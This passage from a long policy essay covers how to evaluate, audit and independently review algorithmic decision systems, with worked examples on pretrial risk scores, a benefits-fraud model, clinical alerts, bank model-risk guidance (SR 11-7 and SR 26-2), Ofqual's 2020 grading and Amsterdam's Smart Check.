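|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Rearrested within two years | 16.3% | 17.1% |

(The first and last rows combine the separate figures that the paper gives for each pairing of decision and recommendation.)

Judges who saw the score released 5.3 more defendants in every 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They still ignored most of the score's recommendations to release. Rearrests were 0.8 points higher, with a 95% range from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher, so it's unclear from the trial whether rearrests rose slightly or not at all.

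Whether the score helped depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a rearrest. If the estimated rise of 0.8 points is right, the score spared about six people from cash bail for each extra rearrest, so it did more good than harm if a rearrest is less than about six times as bad as a bail order. If the true rise were 2.3 points, the ratio would be about two. Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which judges may also regret setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The worse they assume cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the score are better than those made without it.

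The trial probably understates the score's potential effect, because the same judges decided both kinds of case and may have applied what they learned from the score in one kind to the other. Utah is also unusual because its judges make this first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The first published results from a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2023 showed little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

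### The outcomes nobody records

A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have come back for the hearing, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) therefore warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead badly. Even if most of the people a court detained would have committed no offence, its records would not show those mistakes.

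The benefits agency's records don't show how many of the 190,000 claims it never opened contain overpayments. The number could be anywhere from zero to 190,000, so the model's 5,400 correct flags could represent every overpayment or fewer than 3% of them. Reviewing the flagged claims more carefully would not narrow that range.

A random audit sample would. The agency picks some unflagged claims by chance and investigates them fully, whatever their score. Suppose it takes 1,900, or one in every hundred. Since 4,600 of the 190,000 contain an overpayment, it should find about

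$$1{,}900 \times \frac{4{,}600}{190{,}000} = 46$$

Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different number. The standard error, a measure of how much it typically varies, is

$$\sqrt{1{,}900 \times 0.0242 \times 0.9758} \approx 6.7$$

If an agency's audit finds 46 overpayments, the 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side, or 33 to 59. Each audited claim represents a hundred, so the agency can estimate that it missed between 3,300 and 5,900 overpayments in all. Its flags therefore catch between 48% and 62% of all overpayments, whereas a year earlier it could not have ruled out a rate of 3%.

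At €500 per investigation, the audit costs €950,000 and recovers about €37,000. A sample of 475 would cost a quarter as much, but the range would be twice as wide, from about 2,000 to 7,200. Managers will be tempted to pick suspicious-looking claims instead, since those recover more money. That would make the estimate useless, because nobody would know how many other claims each one represented.

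The agency should also mix the audit files with the flagged ones and not tell investigators which are which. Investigators who know that the model flagged a claimant may look harder, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. The audit can also find claimants the agency has underpaid, if the form has a place to record them. But it can't detect what investigators miss, so an overpayment that an employer has hidden from them will count as an honest claim in both groups.

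Researchers can sometimes manage without an audit. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, lenient judges release people whom strict ones would have detained, and the outcomes of those released supply some of the missing data. In Utah, Imai and colleagues obtained the same files the judges had read, including the police officers' statements, so they could compare similar defendants who received different decisions. A benefits agency cannot make such comparisons if it never opens a low-scoring claim.

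### Predictions that change what they predict

Once staff act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the outcomes used to judge the model. Researchers call this performative prediction, and it can make a helpful system appear to fail or a harmful one appear to work well.

Imagine a hospital whose model gives a high score to 100 of its 1,000 patients. Before anyone uses the scores, 40 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 die. The hospital might then respond to the scores in one of two ways.

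| | Deaths among 100 high scorers | Deaths among 900 others | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the scores | 40 | 45 | 85 | 0.70 |
| Doctors give high scorers an effective treatment | 10 | 45 | 55 | 0.54 |
| Doctors give up on high scorers | 60 | 45 | 105 | 0.76 |

If doctors treat the patients with high scores well, the model saves 30 lives and its AUC falls almost to that of a coin toss. If they decide that those patients are beyond help, 20 more people die and the AUC rises. A manager who looked only at the AUC would therefore switch off the system when it saves lives and keep it when it causes deaths.

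*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that cases like the last row can occur. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed risks both before and after doctors start using it, the model is not useful for choosing treatment. If patients with high scores still die exactly as often as predicted, acting on the scores did not reduce their deaths.

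A model's measured performance can fall after deployment because doctors act on its predictions and prevent harm. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them. The AUC of one fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after six months, and it increasingly overestimated risk. The model may have become outdated as patients or treatments changed, but the same results could appear if doctors had prevented some of the predicted harm. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such treatment a confounding medical intervention, because it changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to judge the model.

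An alert can sometimes bring about the outcome used to judge whether it was correct. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and it then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the hospitals had already been using the old version and recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new one arrived.

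The benefits agency also has a feedback loop, because it trains each new model on what investigators found. The model keeps learning that irregular wages are suspicious, while errors among people with steady wages go unrecorded because nobody looks for them. Adding the audit sample to the training data would weaken the loop, as long as the agency counts each audited claim as the hundred claims it represents.

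Old data can mislead in the other direction too. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, fewer people will miss their hearings, but a score trained on earlier years will keep predicting the old rate. Raji and colleagues call such forecasts "zombie predictions" and suggest predicting what would happen under each available decision instead. This approach handles policy changes better, but it needs data on people who received each decision.

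### An automated gate and the changes nobody tests

Software companies have recently run into the same problem. Many now build products on large language models and change those products constantly. They can try each change in an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version, but this takes time. So they run an automated evaluation first and increasingly use its result to decide on the change.

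In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies a gate of this kind for an AI customer-support agent. The company ships a change without a test if it raises the evaluation score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drops it if it lowers the score by 3.02 points or more, and A/B tests it otherwise. The thresholds keep the chance that a shipped change fails to help users at 10% or less, as long as the evaluation keeps predicting real results as it did in the past.

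After the gate goes live, the company measures real results only for the middling changes. It gets no evidence about whether the changes it ships on the evaluation alone worked, although mistakes there do the most harm. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests could look exactly as they would if the gate worked perfectly, no matter how many of these shipped changes are failures, even if all of them are.

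Partway through a simulation, large gains in the evaluation score stop corresponding to gains for users, as might happen if engineers had learned to optimize for the evaluation. The company still ships about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but 31% of those now fail to help, three times the promised limit. A monitor that watches the remaining A/B tests detects the break in 1.7% of runs and raises a false alarm before it in 4.7%.

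When the company instead sent a random 40% of the changes it was about to ship to an A/B test as well, it detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds. It shipped 23 failed changes per run after the break, down from 59. These figures depend on how Schultzberg built the simulation, and the best share to audit is still an open question. The company needs to audit such a large share because it ships so few changes. Even 40% gives it only about eight audits a round, while the benefits agency gets 1,900 audits from 1% of its unflagged claims.

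The agency's threshold works like the gate. Suppose a popular payroll program starts misreporting overtime in a way that the model scores as normal, and the number of missed overpayments doubles to 9,200. The agency's flags would still be right 54% of the time, and nothing in its records would look unusual, but the next audit would find about 92 overpayments instead of 46.

### Choosing a comparison

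An audit sample shows what the agency misses, but not whether the model does better than the old rules. Some ways to compare the two are much more reliable than others.

| Design | What the benefits agency would do | What it can establish | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Split claims by lot; use the model on one half and the old rules on the other | Whether the model causes more errors to come to light | Staff may carry habits from one half to the other; rare harms need very large numbers |
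| Staggered rollout | Introduce the model office by office, in random order | The same, usually less precisely | Few offices; no comparison left once every office has the model |
| Comparison at the threshold | Compare claimants just above and just below the cut-off | What a flag does to people near the cut-off | Effects may differ for everyone else |
| Before-and-after comparison | Compare this year with last year | That something changed | Wages, laws and staffing may have changed too |
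| Dashboard | Track flags, correct flags, overrides and delays | That the pipeline is running as usual, or that something odd has happened | No comparison, and no view of unflagged claims |

In the trial, the agency would divide its 200,000 claims at random into two halves and investigate 5,000 from each. If the model found 2,700 overpayments in its half and the old rules found 1,500 in theirs, at €800 each the model would bring in €960,000 more for the same amount of work. Over a full year of 10,000 investigations, it would bring in €1.92 million more than the old rules, but the investigations would still cost €680,000 more than they recovered. A trial that compares the model only with the old rules can't show whether the agency should investigate so many people at all. To test that, the agency could exempt some claims from investigation altogether and see whether errors grow.

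A staggered rollout suits an agency that can't train every office at once. Suppose the offices that get the model first go from correcting 20 errors per 1,000 claims to 27, while those still waiting go from 20 to 24. A before-and-after comparison of the first offices would attribute all seven extra corrections to the model. But corrections also rose by four in the waiting offices, perhaps because of better wage data, which suggests that the model accounts for only three of the seven.

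Before-and-after results often attract the most attention because they are so large. New Jersey replaced much of its cash bail with decisions based on the PSA in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then, but they warn that such successes are hard to separate from wider reforms in how prosecutors work. The same caution applies to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants without a rise in missed court dates or new charges, but it had changed other policies along with the score. Its results are therefore a weak reason for another county to adopt the score alone.

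*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that patients were 19% less likely to die where hospitals used alerts. This is an association, and the alerts may not be the cause. Hospitals that install alerts often retrain staff at the same time. A hospital that starts looking for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded patients even if treatment doesn't improve.

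Dashboards are still worth having because they are inexpensive and work well as quick alarms. If the number of flags triples overnight, the agency shouldn't wait for a trial before responding. Dashboards become a problem when managers present a steady line as evidence that the system works.

### Is it fair to randomise?

Many people dislike the idea of a public body deciding at random who gets treated differently. A doctor who believes the pooled sepsis result, which implies roughly three fewer deaths per 100 patients, has a serious reason not to withhold alerts from anyone.

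The usual reply is that a trial is wrong only when the answer is already known. For most decision systems it isn't, as the modest effects on judges and the weak results in Wisconsin suggest. Giving an untested system to everyone is also an experiment, but people learn little from it. This reply is strongest before a system is in general use. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals had come to depend on them for patient care. A hospital that thinks it may need evidence later should collect it during the rollout, when some wards will be waiting for the system anyway.

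What the lottery decides also matters. In Utah it determined whether the judge saw a score, and a judge still decided every case. Releasing defendants by lot to see who offends would be much harder to defend. Lending falls in between. A bank could approve a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off and learn whether they repay, but some would default and be worse off for having borrowed. The bank should keep those loans small and bear the losses itself. Where help is scarce, as with the town's housing places, some people will go without whatever the town does. A lottery among people whom the council considers equally deserving is at least as fair as first come, first served, and it lets the council measure how much the support helps.

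Random audits raise a different objection, because they burden people whom nobody suspects. Of the 1,900 claimants in the agency's sample, about 1,854 have done nothing wrong. If each investigation does €300 of harm, as the agency's written objective assumes, the audit does about €556,000 of harm to them on top of its cost. The agency can reduce this harm by checking records and contacting employers first, leaving payments unchanged until it has made a ruling, and paying people for their time. It can also point out that the 4,600 honest people it already flags every year bear the same burden, many of them repeatedly, while random selection at least spreads it evenly. If the agency can't make an investigation tolerable for a random claimant, it should also question whether one is tolerable for the care worker.

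Consent is harder to deal with. The Utah defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a score, and telling them might have changed how they behaved. Letting claimants opt out of an audit would bias the sample, since those with something to hide would be the most likely to opt out. An agency that can't ask each person for consent should publish its plan beforehand, have people outside the project approve it, and set a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

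### Who should own the measurements

Vendors can't do this work for their customers. Epic's model needed very different alert thresholds in different health systems, so a figure from one hospital is a poor guide to the next. Vendors also don't see what happens to people afterwards, while the deployer does, or could if it linked its records. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes a detailed evaluation of its pretrial score but no data on how judges' release decisions change with it. Outsiders can therefore check how well the score predicts but not whether it makes a difference.

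Within the benefits agency, the team that runs the model should keep the dashboard, because the team needs to react within hours. It should not draw the audit sample or choose the outcome measures, since its reputation depends on the results. A small evaluation unit with its own budget should do both and report directly to the committee that can change the objective. The budget has to be separate because the audit costs €950,000 and recovers €37,000, so a manager under pressure will cut it first.

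Before it signs a contract, the agency also has to secure the right to a log of every score, including those below the threshold, and of the model version that produced it. It also needs permission to withhold the score from staff in randomly chosen cases. Without the low scores, the evaluation unit could still estimate how many overpayments the model missed, but it couldn't tell whether they were just below the threshold, where a few more investigators would find them, or among the claims with the lowest scores.

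## Independent review with the power to change or stop a system

The benefits agency's evaluation unit can tell the committee how many overpayments the model misses and which group gets more of the wrong flags. Somebody then has to find out why and get the model changed, even if its builders disagree. American banks have the most developed routine for this because regulators have pressed them since 2011 to review their models.

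In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker column by a critic of the regulators, traces the guidance to problems before the 2008 crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a bad market, and nobody with enough independence had challenged them.

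### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 is built around effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. In the 2011 text, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

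Many people at the benefits agency meet one or two of these conditions. The data scientist who built the model has the expertise but would be judging their own work. A university statistician has expertise and independence, but the agency may ignore their reports. The agency head could stop the model but can't tell whether it works well. An investigator who has cleared 18 people with the same payroll error knows something important but has no authority over the model.

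Independence on an organisation chart isn't enough if the reviewer's bonus depends on approving models on time, so the 2011 text also covered pay and workplace culture. It warned against leaving review to a model's users, since they rarely question results that favour them. For example, a team judged on how much money it recovers has little reason to check whether the model overlooks people the agency underpays.

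The FDIC text gives reviewers explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and gives risk-control staff authority to restrict a model's use. If reviewers find serious faults before launch, the bank should hold the model back or allow it only under tight limits, and reject it if the faults can't be fixed. The text also suggests checking whether reviewers have real influence by looking for models that the bank changed because of their findings.

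### What the reviewers examine

A review has three main parts. In the first, reviewers assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the design suits its purpose, which assumptions it relies on and whether the developers have justified any proxies. At the benefits agency, they would ask what justifies using overpayments recorded by earlier investigators as a proxy for what people are owed, and they could ask this before the model had scored anyone. Asking the same question about the hospital software that predicted cost in place of illness might have exposed the fault years earlier.

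Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, using data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The bank decides in advance how large an error it will accept. When developers adjust a model, reviewers run the old and new versions side by side, and if the new one does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one. The bank cannot compare predictions with outcomes for applicants it refused, because it has no outcomes for them. This is the selective-labels problem.

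Ongoing monitoring checks that the data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without permission and that staff use the model only for its intended purpose. It also includes studying overrides. According to the FDIC text, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means that the model needs revision. Reviews of individual cases can then provide evidence about the system, as they could have done with the 900 wrong flags that came from one payroll program.

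Reviewers also have to look at models together. Suppose the agency has three models, for overpayments, false identities and housing supplements, and each wrongly flags 2% of the 190,000 honest claimants. If their errors are independent, only one or two people will be flagged by all three:

$$190{,}000 \times 0.02^3 \approx 1.5$$

If all three models misread the same wage records, however, the same 3,800 people could face all three investigations. A reviewer assigned to any one model would see a 2% error rate in both cases. Banks call this aggregate risk. To find it, they need an inventory of models that lists each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and next review date. With an inventory, the agency could look up every model that uses the payroll field the same day it discovers the field is wrong.

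The banking approach is mainly concerned with harm to the bank, which is a limitation for anyone who copies it. The 2011 text defined model risk as adverse consequences such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation, and the 2026 text narrows it to adverse financial consequences. A lending model that turns away good applicants from a small group may cost the bank almost nothing. The benefits agency would have to define model risk to include harm to the people its decisions affect, such as the five weeks the care worker lost.

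### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks most concerned | $1 billion or more in assets, in the FDIC's version | More than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Most methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods only; not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI |
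| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Reviewers' independence | Detailed advice on separation, pay and authority | Still necessary, but the rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
| If a bank doesn't comply | Widely treated as an expectation | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |

Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. But reviewers can no longer tell a reluctant manager that examiners expect an annual review.

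Supporters say the old guidance had become a burden its writers never intended. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reports complaints that examiners applied it too rigidly, especially at small banks. The regulators cite supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a more favourable column, argues that SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. The supporters have a point, because a small bank that spends months documenting a spreadsheet has less time to examine its lending model.

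The critical column in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly, but objects that regulators removed the old framework for such systems without replacing it. It adds that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, so having the right bodies on paper proves little. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a broader complaint from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

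Excluding simple rules from the definition seems a mistake, at least when it is used outside banking, because a system's capacity for harm depends more on what it can do to people than on how complicated it is. Robodebt's unlawful debts, for example, came from arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do.

The OCC took that view of generative and agentic AI in November. Its new framework for examiners, OCC (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent presidential order, and rates systems by how much authority they have and what could happen if they fail. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. The framework fills part of the gap, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no enforceable requirements and no expectations for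 banks.

Examiners are still asking questions, and by June they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argues that they already have useful tools for this. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own list of questions and documents in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A bank may therefore still have to explain how it challenges its models, though examiners will vary in how hard they press.

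### Ofqual's grading algorithm

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, issued grades that it had to withdraw within days, despite having plenty of expertise. Ofqual had advised holding that summer's exams with social distancing, but the education minister cancelled them because of the pandemic and directed it to standardise teachers' assessments instead and to prevent excessive grade inflation.

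Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Ofqual had tested 11 models on predicting the 2019 results and picked the most accurate one. But an outstanding pupil at a school with a history of poor results could get a lower grade than an equally good pupil elsewhere.

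The independence of Ofqual's technical advisory group was in dispute before the results came out. Ashby and Witherspoon, the president and vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained that the group had too few members from outside government and the exam regulators. The society offered two statisticians, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The society believed the agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the chosen model for years (five, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*).

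Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied in a published letter, Ofqual (2020), that the society had misread the agreement. He wrote that it covered only confidential information and that members could discuss the model freely once Ofqual had published the details. The society accepted that advisers shouldn't give a running commentary. But Ofqual published the details of the model on results day, so even on Taylor's reading, an adviser who saw a serious fault in the model could not have described it publicly until pupils had their grades.

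More outside statisticians would not have been enough without authority over the model. The advisory group could advise Ofqual but could not alter the model or stop its use. The minister had chosen the approach. Ofqual later told Parliament that it could have rejected the minister's direction but decided not to because it believed grades would let students move on to their next stage. Tes reports that the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee said Ofqual had known about the problem for high achievers at weak schools, found no solution and carried on. The chief regulator had appeared before the committee in June and had not warned it about the problem.

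*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the models used to calculate grades across the UK, found that the teams had acted with integrity. It also found that outside technical challenge was limited and that statisticians had reached little consensus on the method. The regulators had checked whether gaps between groups of pupils widened, and found that they had not. But individual grades received little scrutiny before results day, and the review considered the resulting complaints predictable. Aggregate checks can miss a serious fault if nobody chooses the right aggregate. A reviewer could have listed the pupils whose calculated grades were furthest below their teachers' estimates and looked for what they had in common.

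Ofqual could fall back on the grade estimates that schools had already submitted. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* describes how discussions on a single Sunday made the switch to those estimates all but inevitable. The switch inflated grades, with the proportion of A-level grades at A or A* rising by 12.9 percentage points, according to figures read out in a later UK Parliament hearing. Ofqual (2025) acknowledges that its duties to maintain standards and to promote public confidence sometimes conflict. In 2020 nobody had decided in advance how much inflation to accept in order to withdraw grades that the public thought unfair.

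### Insiders, outsiders and the reviewers' own reviewers

Outside reviewers are freer to criticise a system, but they may not know where to look for problems. A statistician new to the benefits agency may not know that one payroll program merges two months' wages, or that investigators who find an underpayment have to tick "no overpayment". The people who know these things mostly work with the model every day and may have helped to design it, so they are less free to criticise it.

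Under the FDIC text's sensible approach, developers may do some of the testing and are an important source of information, but someone independent must review their work and do further tests. Outside reviewers cost money and take time, and a bank needs at least one employee who can understand their findings. SR 26-2 gives banks more freedom in how they arrange independent review. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* quotes a practitioner who thinks using external reviewers is defensible if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners. That is reasonable for a bank whose reviewers already win arguments, but a separate reporting line may be the only protection reviewers have in an organisation where they usually lose.

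Reviewers can also become too friendly, too busy or too cautious to object. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's internal auditors check whether the reviewers are objective, competent and senior enough to be heard, whether reviews happen on time and whether anyone enforces limits on a model's use. The auditors don't repeat the reviewers' work, and those who help to review a model may not judge the review system. The board and the government's bank examiners sit above the auditors. Each layer adds cost, and at some point an additional layer only checks paperwork.

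The agency can test its reviewers by secretly planting errors in copies of its models. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 genuine errors. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers are finding about 60% of each, so there are probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 genuine errors, of which eight remain unfound. This estimate is rough, and planted errors may well be easier to find, but it is more informative about the reviewers than a count of signed reports. The agency should also count how often a review leads to a change, though this count becomes less useful if reviewers know about it and start asking for trivial changes.

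### Five ways to act

A committee that can only approve a model or cancel it will usually approve it, because cancelling seems too drastic for most faults. It should have several options.

| Action | When it fits | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Limit use | The model works for some cases and not others | Stop scoring people with irregular wages |
| Retune | The target is right but the settings are wrong | Raise the threshold, so that investigators open fewer files |
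| Change the objective | The model is good at the wrong task | Count underpayments as errors to be found |
| Suspend | People may be suffering harm and nobody knows why | Stop all flags while analysts look for the cause |
| Retire | The model is no better than an alternative, or the purpose has gone | Return to written rules, or investigate far fewer claims |

Managers tend to prefer retuning, because the developers can do it in a week and nobody has to admit that the objective was wrong. But changing the threshold won't make the model detect underpayments if its training data contain none. To retire a model, staff have to switch it off, find any other models that use its scores, and keep its records so that people can still contest past decisions.

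Suspending a system should be easier than restarting it. A duty manager who sees the number of flags triple overnight should be able to stop them without calling a meeting, but only the committee should be able to turn them back on. If the manager stops them by mistake, the agency loses a few days of flags.

### Triggers, owners and fallbacks

The benefits agency's written objective already has a trigger, which is met when the ratio between groups' rates of wrong flags exceeds its limit of 1.25 for two quarters in a row. With rates of 2% and 4%, the ratio is 2, so the model breaches the limit immediately.

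Whether to wait for a second quarter depends on the size of the groups, and for these two, one quarter is enough. In one quarter the agency handles about 37,500 honest claimants from group A and 10,000 from group B. If the true rates were both 2%, chance alone would push the measured ratio over the limit in only about one quarter in 200, or twice a century. Waiting protects the agency from that rare false alarm, but in the meantime the model wrongly flags another 200 people in group B who would have been left alone at group A's rate.

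For a group with only 1,000 honest claimants a quarter, chance would cause a breach about one quarter in three. Even two breaches running would be fairly common, so the agency should wait for a year's data or use the breach as a reason to investigate and not to stop. (These figures assume that errors are independent. If the model keeps flagging the same people, false alarms will be more frequent.)

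Vague triggers tend to fail because of sunk costs. Suppose the agency has spent €3 million on a model that loses €680,000 a year after paying for investigations. The agency can't recover the €3 million by continuing, and three more years would lose it about €2 million more. But the manager who asked for the money will find it painful to stop. If the rule is to "review the system if performance is unsatisfactory", that manager can always say that performance is nearly satisfactory and the next version will fix it. A number agreed before launch is harder to argue with, because people chose it before they had a project to defend.

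A fixed trigger can be wrong, for instance if a change in the law doubles the number of errors in claims. The committee should be able to waive the trigger, but only in writing, for a set period, and never on the model owner's word alone. The FDIC text similarly allows temporary exceptions to its review requirements, with deadlines and limits on use.

The model owner is the person who answers for how the organisation uses the model and how well it performs. The critic in American Banker asks whether a bank could name that person for every AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. At a UK Parliament hearing on England's 2020 exam grades, the Education Committee's chair suggested that there was perhaps no single clear authority. The chair pointed out that the minister had directed Ofqual on the method, yet a later statement from the education department implied that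 Ofqual had decided to switch to schools' own grades.

A trigger also needs a fallback that works. The agency could return to its previous written rules, under which 30% of investigations in the imagined trial found an overpayment, compared with 54% under the model. Over three months with 2,500 investigations, it would find 600 fewer overpayments, worth €480,000, and investigate 600 more honest people. Some people may accept these results if the old rules treat the two groups equally, but the agency needs to know about them before it switches. It could instead suspend the model and open fewer investigations. Whichever fallback it chooses, a few staff should use it on real claims every month so that someone still knows how it works after three years.

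### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped a similar system at the pilot stage. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the case in 2025. The city had built Smart Check to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look, and hoped to investigate fewer people and treat them more fairly than its caseworkers did. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age.

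In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000 on it.

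Those who favour careful experiments thought the city had acted as it should, because it consulted experts, tested for bias, ran a pilot and accepted the result. But Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the problems were fundamental and that nobody should have used the model on real people. The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had also opposed the model.

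The pilot tested only whether this model did better than caseworkers, and the result was fairly clear. Even a successful pilot would not have settled whether the city should screen welfare applicants for fraud in this way at all. Ending the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers, who may have biases of their own. Stopping was easy partly because the caseworkers were still there, and it would have been much harder if the city had dismissed them to pay for the software.

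### Does this kind of review improve results?

There is little direct evidence that independent review with this power prevents failures. Regulators justified SR 26-2 by their experience and by feedback from banks, and the critic in American Banker appeals to the 2008 crisis. Neither cites a study comparing banks with strong and weak review. Such a study would be hard to do, because a well-run bank probably has both good reviewers and good models, and SR 11-7 applied to large banks all at once. Ofqual's case shows how a system can fail when reviewers lack standing, but it can't show how often reviewers with standing would have prevented such a failure.

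The case for effective challenge therefore rests mostly on its logic. Someone who can't understand a model, depends on its success or has no way to change it is unlikely to fix it. That is a good reason to meet all three conditions, but it doesn't show how much to spend on reviewers, or whether an annual review is better than one every three years.

The change in 2026 may help answer this. Some banks with between $1 billion and $30 billion in assets will keep their annual reviews and others will drop them. The more careful banks will probably keep theirs, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Comparing banks just above and just below $30 billion would be fairer, though there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect. Researchers would also need to record what happened to borrowers, because a bank can turn away creditworthy people for years without showing a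 loss.

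## Carrying complaints, appeals and warnings up to those who set the rules

A committee that can change or stop a model can act only on the problems it hears about. At the benefits agency, the first to notice a problem are people who never meet the committee, such as the care worker who writes that this is her fifth investigation, or an investigator who has cleared 18 people with the same payroll error.

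What investigators know gets lost through steps that all seem reasonable. An investigator sees that an employer filed two months' wages as one, but the form has only two boxes, so the investigator ticks "no overpayment" and the cause of the error goes unrecorded. A team leader adds up the ticks, and the regional office uses the totals to calculate the share of flags that were right. Every figure is correct, but the committee learns only that 54% of flags were right, not why the others were wrong.

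Some managers also hold back bad news about their own work. If warnings have to pass through four levels of management and each level passes on half of them, one in 16 reaches the top. Even if each level passes on 80%, fewer than half get there.

### How much a committee needs to know

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states something can be in:

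$$\text{variety of outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{variety of disturbances}}{\text{variety of responses}}$$

The law holds when the same response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, so each response can put right only one disturbance. Suppose 12 different faults can affect the agency's model, and the committee has five possible actions, from limiting the model's use to retiring it. The committee can then put right at most five of the faults. If its reports show only whether the share of correct flags has risen or fallen, it can put right at most two, because it has only two possible reports on which to base its choice of action.

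Real actions are often less specific than that. Suspending the model stops the harm from all 12 faults at once, so even a badly informed committee should be able to do it, though it still won't know what to repair.

No committee can read 10,000 files, so someone has to decide which differences between cases to report upwards. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who built on Ashby's work, proposed a design for this in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model lists the functions any organisation needs to survive.

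| Function | What it does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Does the daily work | Investigators and the model |
| Coordination | Stops units from getting in each other's way | A shared calendar, so that two teams don't investigate one person at once |
| Control and audit | Allocates resources, and checks the work directly without relying on managers' reports | Operations managers; the evaluation unit |
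| Intelligence | Watches the outside world and the future | Staff who follow court rulings, payroll software and changes in work |
| Policy | Decides what the organisation is for | The agency head and the committee |
| Alarm channel | Carries urgent signals past the hierarchy | A direct line from investigators and claimants to the committee |

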